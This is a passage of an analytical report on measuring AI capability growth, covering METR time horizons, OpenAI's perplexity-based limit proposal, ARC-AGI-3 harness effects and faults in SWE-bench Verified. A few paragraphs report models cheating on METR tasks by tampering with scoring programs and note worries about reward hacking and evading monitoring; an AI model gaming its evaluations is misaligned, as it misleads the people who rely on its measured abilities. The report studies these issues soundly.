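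| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

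In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The model was still the newest entry on METR's page at the start of September.

METR summarises the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. The January 2026 table shows the time horizon doubling about every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). The formula linking Epoch's index to time horizons implies growth close to the since-2023 rate, at 7.6-fold a year for about the same period.

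Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of window. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Models would reach that level around the beginning of 2027 if the time horizon doubled every 89 days, or in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days.

The windows give different growth rates because the logarithm of the time horizon hasn't risen in a straight line. The horizon grew by about half a doubling in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by six doublings in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. A line that starts in 2023 includes the slow stretch, and one that starts in 2024 mostly leaves it out. Epoch's index was also nearly flat in the year after GPT-4, so the slow stretch is probably not specific to METR's tasks. But starting the window just after a pause always gives a faster growth estimate than starting just before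 it.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. On the old suite, the time horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or one doubling every 187 days. On the new suite, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the same two models, or one doubling every 148 days. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed, but METR reused the old estimates for the oldest models instead of running them on the new tasks.

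Equal multiples of human time may also not add equal difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty for AI depends on human time by fitting a flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

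Models crossed much of this easy stretch between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 may overstate the improvement. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the growth, because the time horizon still doubled about every 100 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, when models were already past it. That rate is very uncertain, though, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

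### The March 2026 correction

METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure in early 2026. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the procedure subtracted a penalty based on β² from the quantity it was supposed to maximise. Statisticians use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too flat.

For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its time horizon, so the data determine the upper part of the curve and the fitting procedure extrapolates it down to 50%. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, had less effect on those of earlier models, and generally raised 80% time horizons. The effect on the trend is small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so even if it applied only to the newest model, the doubling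 time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 94.

Other modelling choices matter more. The formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but models do sometimes fail them, and a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR's analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Using other reasonable curves lowers the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

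A few tasks can have as large an effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR repeated the analysis with only the private tasks. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench tasks, some of which the model completed successfully every time. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the influence of a few tasks rather than contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

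The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts by baseliners are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest times tend to be overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

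Most of these changes lower the estimates for the newest models, so the published values are more likely to be too high than too low, if one accepts the tasks themselves. The revised estimates mostly stay within the published intervals, which mainly reflect uncertainty from the small number of tasks.

### Where the measure gives out

The suite had few tasks at the relevant lengths even before the best models reached its upper end. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that determined the results in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet METR estimated its time horizon at 59 minutes, because its failure on every task between two and four hours lowered the whole fitted curve.

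The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, but baseliners produced measured times for only five of them, and the researchers estimated the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30, so METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the new suite nearly saturated, a month after its release. Claude Mythos Preview's figure of at least 16 hours is therefore a lower limit, and it can't show whether growth sped up or slowed in spring 2026.

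Cheating makes the problem worse. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that measures its result. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide the final scores. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

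The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the fastest of METR's rates. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates the model's ability if the model would have solved the task honestly had it been unable to cheat, though it seems fair because the model hasn't done the task. Leaving out the run introduces another bias if models cheat more often on tasks they can't solve. Both higher figures are far beyond the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

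METR has since turned to other measures, including the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a human yield the same improvement. The AI is the better value below that budget, and the human above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached meaningful ones. The test measures the size of improvements, so it remains usable after a model passes any fixed threshold. But it covers only one project, and the human cost comes from two contributors' recollections and a language model's estimate.

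METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes "getting harder to measure" in its full title. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's investigation of Anthropic, which used capability-index scores. The investigation found that capabilities had advanced at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

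### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, thinks 50% is too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a chart that requires success only half the time doesn't address. He adds that METR's tasks are exhausted only at the 50% level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room for improvement.

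METR accepts part of this. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a model with a four-hour time horizon can't take over every task under four hours. But the choice of 50% hardly affects the measured pace. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

A 99% time horizon would be hard to measure. METR thinks it would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, and the share with faulty scoring would have to be far below 1%. If that share were 2%, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

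Even the 80% figures are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests, because they come from the same two-parameter curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% time horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at any task. The 80% horizon is further below the task suite's upper limit, but METR would need a more flexible curve and more tasks to take advantage of that.

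### The choice of software tasks

Marcus also objects that the chart covers software, not general intelligence. METR agrees that the chart doesn't describe every kind of work. As Ord explains, METR chose the tasks to indicate how far AI agents could help with AI research, and software is a sensible choice for that purpose.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also applies the method to other fields. It reports time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, contest mathematics and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The trends in different fields look similar, but a time horizon from one field can't be used for another.

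Within software, too, the time a task takes people is not always a good guide to how hard it is for models. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success, even though price should roughly reflect the hours of work. In the note on limitations, the METR researcher says they don't know why.

None of these tests isolates causal reasoning, although some of the tasks call for it. METR's example of a typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program is intervening, the second rung of Pearl's ladder. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that a GPT-4 version from late 2023 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. This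 suggests that models learned to make better use of the results of their actions. But automatic scoring checks only the finished work, so an agent that finds the repair by trial and error gets the same score as one that understands the cause.

### Who the baseliners were

Nathan Witkin, in an article for *Transformer*, criticises the choice of people who set the human times. In *Against the METR graph*, he calls them a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

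METR acknowledges that the best engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster, which would shorten the estimated task lengths and the time horizons. However, METR calculated the lengths only from successful attempts, which were 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably need more than six hours to finish, so including such attempts would make the estimates longer. METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the tasks' difficulty.

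If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every time horizon changes by that factor but the doubling time stays the same, so METR trusts the slope of the trend more than the value for any one model. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If the researchers systematically overestimated the times for those tasks, some of the acceleration in 2025 would be an artefact.

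Familiarity with the work affects how long a task takes even more than skill does. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers to make a small set of real changes to METR's own code. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer.

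### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Witkin considers many of them extremely unrealistic, citing METR's own published list of differences from real work. For example, the tasks don't require an agent to coordinate with others, and few penalize mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues tested the objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This supports METR's estimate of the rate of progress more than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. However, even the messier tasks could be scored by a program, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

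Laboratories' own records allow a more direct comparison. According to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

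Under METR's formula, the two ranges in OpenAI's data roughly imply a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn. The later value is far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for a model it added in May. The growth implies a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's trend since 2024 but faster than its trend since 2019. OpenAI warns that its employees may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the comparison over time is uncertain.

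The difference in level may come more from differences between the people timed than from differences between the agents. If OpenAI's times describe employees who know the company's software, and the factor of 5 to 18 from METR's small test applies, a two-hour task could take an outside contractor 10 to 36 hours. The agents' results at OpenAI would then be roughly compatible with METR's estimates. The chart would still mislead a manager who read 16 hours as two days of an experienced employee's work.

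## OpenAI's proposal to track progress by language-modelling loss

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both need new tasks whenever the old ones become too easy for models. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs only text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts how well the company's models predict text that was not in their training data. Pachocki wants AI developers to use such figures to agree on when to hold back.

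The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026. Each value is for a base model, which has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, turn the base model into an assistant. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

### Loss and perplexity

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the test text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, then averaging over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

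loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.03 nats per token (nats are the units for natural logarithms), and the perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 to 6.7.

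OpenAI plots the loss, which it calls log-perplexity. The last column converts the published values into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
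| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki proposes that developers set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to go below a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

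### Why the text and the tokens have to match

A model's loss is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was tested on and trained on. Repetitive code is easier to predict than poetry, and a model trained on a lot of code will predict code better than an equally able model that was not. OpenAI concedes that its code sample is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

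Changes in training data make losses hard to compare even when the test text stays the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models with different training data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They found that better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If data also drives progress at the large laboratories, part of the improvement in OpenAI's curve could come from training data becoming more similar to the test text.

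The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, matters too. Suppose that two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 300 nats. One tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250. The first model's loss is 1.0 per token and the second's is 1.2, although neither predicts the file better. Dividing by bytes removes the difference:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

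Both models then score 0.43.

OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Even a small effect would matter, because GPT-4o's log-perplexity is about 0.904, barely below GPT-4's. If the new tokenizer split the code into just 2% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's log-perplexity per old token would be 0.886, and the improvement would be about four times as large.

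Outsiders can't settle such questions because they don't have the text. Microsoft is an exception. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Microsoft's test shows that two laboratories can share the benchmark, but it does not verify OpenAI's figures for its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the arrangement a special case and suggested that laboratories might need to report bits per byte.

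Anthropic published its own curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan warned that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

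### A measure without a pass mark

GPT-4 largely saturated the tests used in GPT-2's time, but language-modelling loss is a continuous measure, so it registers small improvements in both weak and strong models. It also reflects every ability that helps predict the text, including abilities nobody has written a test for.

Loss also has an advantage over training computation, because better methods let developers build stronger models with the same computation. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. A limit set at that level would have missed those models, some of which were the most capable of their time.

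Loss has a floor, because no model can predict every token with certainty. OpenAI does not know where the floor is for its code. If it were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the loss above the floor, but if it were 0.3, only about a quarter. Progress will seem to slow near the floor even if models keep improving.

### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

The idea of steering by loss goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Kaplan and McCandlish wrote with colleagues at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. They found that loss falls as a power law of training computation. With their exponent of about 0.05, ten times more computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a reduction of 11%. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that includes the floor:

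L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used this approach to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Particular skills were harder to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Consider an answer of ten tokens that counts as correct only if every token is right, and assume that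 errors are independent:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss falls by 0.14 between the first two rows, and the score rises by 8 points. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by only 0.04, but the score rises by 30 points. Giving credit for each correct token would show steady improvement.

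This explains many jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Models of different sizes also performed alike at the same loss if they shared training data and a tokenizer. This supports Pachocki's view that new abilities depend mainly on loss. But the researchers identified the thresholds only after models had crossed them. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly objected to OpenAI's chart because nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

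Pachocki concedes that this was not clear in advance. His strongest example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz doubts that this shows how much the lower loss contributed, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. Release date confounds the comparison, as severity does in the hospital example.

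An average over tokens can also hide the improvement that matters. If one token in 1,000 determines whether a program works, raising its probability from 10% to 90% lowers the average loss by only 0.0022. A barely noticeable increase in the probability of every token, from 90% to 90.2%, lowers the loss by the same amount.

### What happens after pretraining

The best evidence against using loss alone comes from comparing it with the capabilities of finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

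| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. The gain came from reinforcement learning and the reasoning mode it produced. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are almost equal, but their capability index values are 130, 133 and 140.

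Loss may still predict capability fairly well among models that receive similar later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack a reasoning mode, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it.

OpenAI acknowledges that written-out reasoning greatly increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. Pachocki answers that later training draws out abilities latent in the base model. Even if he is right, a developer can't use the loss to predict how much ability later training will draw out.

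A limit would also give developers a reason to game the measure. A developer could leave code out of pretraining to keep a model's loss on a code sample high, then teach the model to program afterwards. IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. He would combine several checks, including capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors working inside the companies.

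### The bend in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's series, much as Epoch had done with its index. In their fit, which leaves out the unreleased model, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

That ratio depends heavily on an unusually flat stretch from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, when the loss fell by only about 0.01, although the change of tokenizer may hide some progress. Most of the early decline came before that, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epoch AI had found that three of its four capability measures accelerated during that stretch, driven by reasoning models. The two kinds of measure therefore place the speed-up about two years apart, and someone watching only the loss would have missed the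 earlier one.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, attributes the second to an ordinary cause, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI likewise mainly credits long-term research and investment in computation. It credits automation less, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Toby Ord worries instead that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of text is small.

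The explanation matters for forecasts. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. If the bend is mostly catching up, the average since 2022, roughly 0.06 a year, may be a better guide. At that rate, the same step would take about a year.

### Loss and causal reasoning

Loss measures how well a model predicts what comes next given what came before, which is a task on the first rung of Pearl's ladder. For the hospital's records, the best possible predictor of recovery, given treatment and severity, has a loss of 0.58 nats per patient. That value is the same whether severity influences the treatment or the treatment influences severity, yet the drug helps in one case and harms in the other. A model could therefore reach the minimum loss without being able to distinguish the two cases.

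Ordinary text contains more than patient records, though critics argue that it contains only descriptions of causal facts. If a passage states the causal structure and ends with the correct recovery rate, a model that can calculate that rate will predict the ending better. Pretraining therefore somewhat rewards causal reasoning. It also rewards repeating the usual conclusion, and if most textbook passages reach that conclusion, this shortcut will lower the loss almost as much.

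OpenAI's loss series can't show whether causal reasoning has improved. It averages loss over code, where few tokens are likely to depend on working out the effect of an intervention, so a large improvement on those tokens would barely change the average. A flat curve wouldn't rule out progress either, because reinforcement learning could improve causal reasoning, as it improved mathematics, without changing the base model's loss.

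A narrower use of loss would be more informative. Researchers could give a model both hospital stories, with identical numbers, and measure the probability it assigns to the correct recommendation in each. That probability could start to rise well before the model began to answer correctly.

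## Benchmarks whose scores changed when the test changed

Changes to a benchmark can move its scores even if the models stay the same. In 2026 this affected three closely watched benchmarks and a popular index. In each case, we can use the published numbers to estimate at least roughly how much of the movement came from the models.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of abstract reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark consists of small two-dimensional puzzle games that the player has never seen, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player takes actions, sees how the grid changes after each one, and over many steps has to work out what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to win.

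ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a model that gets through a level by trying everything scores low. People can solve every game, but few match the baseline throughout. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%.

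| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the launch) | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of ARC Prize's launch paper. ARC Prize published both Astra scores on the same day in September.

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion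 with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize then tested Astra on its semi-private games with two setups. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the visible notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

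| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

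Under the Standard harness, oddly, scores were twice as high with reasoning turned off as with low-effort reasoning. This may be because a model with reasoning off works through the problem in its visible notes, which this harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of that work in private reasoning, which is then lost.

The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. The adapter score better reflects what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize now reports both, though it thinks a future system with fully general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions.

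Subtracting one score from another can mislead when the two come from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentioned Astra's different harness in a footnote. The comparison spread widely, and TNW admits printing it without the caveat.

That 92-point difference can be split between the model and the harness in more than one way. Under the Standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points, and the adapter added another 37 to Astra's score. If the adapter had roughly tripled Sol's score on these games, as OpenAI's settings did on the public ones, Sol would have reached about 23%. The harness would then account for 15 points and the model for 77. Memory seems to help a model more when it has worked out something useful to remember. By either calculation, the model accounts for more than half of the difference.

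A harness that discards reasoning lowers the scores of models that depend on it, and switching partway through a series to a harness that keeps reasoning makes progress look faster than it was. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is mostly free of these distortions, but the harness may have changed slightly between July and September. In OpenAI's July description, old notes drop out of view, whereas in ARC Prize's September description, the model keeps its notes throughout a game.

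The kind of task also contributed to the speed of the rise. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Scores on such a test can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, so neither the flat stretch nor the jump is a good guide to the general rate of progress.

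ARC-AGI-3 bears on causal reasoning more directly than the other measures so far, because a player can learn the rules only by intervening. ARC Prize describes the task as building "causal world models" and considers Astra to have done so. Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. But the games are much simpler than most other causal problems, because the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

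### Faulty tests and remembered answers in SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a fix that programmers made to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. Its own fix counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI, which had produced the benchmark in 2024 by filtering an older collection, audited it to find out whether the models or the problems were holding the score down. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

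The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires a detail missing from the description. One test loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check work outside the description. In one example, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other defects.

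The auditors found faulty tests in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined, all of which o3 often failed. Faulty tests can cause such failures, so the error rate in this sample is probably higher than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The true rate may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems, but o3 solved those consistently, which would be difficult if their tests rejected correct repairs.

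If no model could solve any of the 82 problems with faulty tests, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of it. Faulty tests therefore make measured progress slower than actual progress, especially when few sound problems remain unsolved. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake this for a slowdown in the models.

Contamination, by contrast, can raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django software project, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than scores had risen in the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't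 prove that the rise was spurious.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the problems, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the material in training, but OpenAI does not estimate how many problems this affected or how many points it added to the models' scores.

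OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The evidence supports the decision better than it supports that explanation. Some tests demand something the task description leaves out, which lowers scores, but memory of the benchmark helps most on those tests, so the two faults partly cancel. The audit doesn't settle which fault is larger, so it is unclear whether the last few points of measured progress are too high or too low.

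OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which its probing had found less contamination. The best score on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro as well.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

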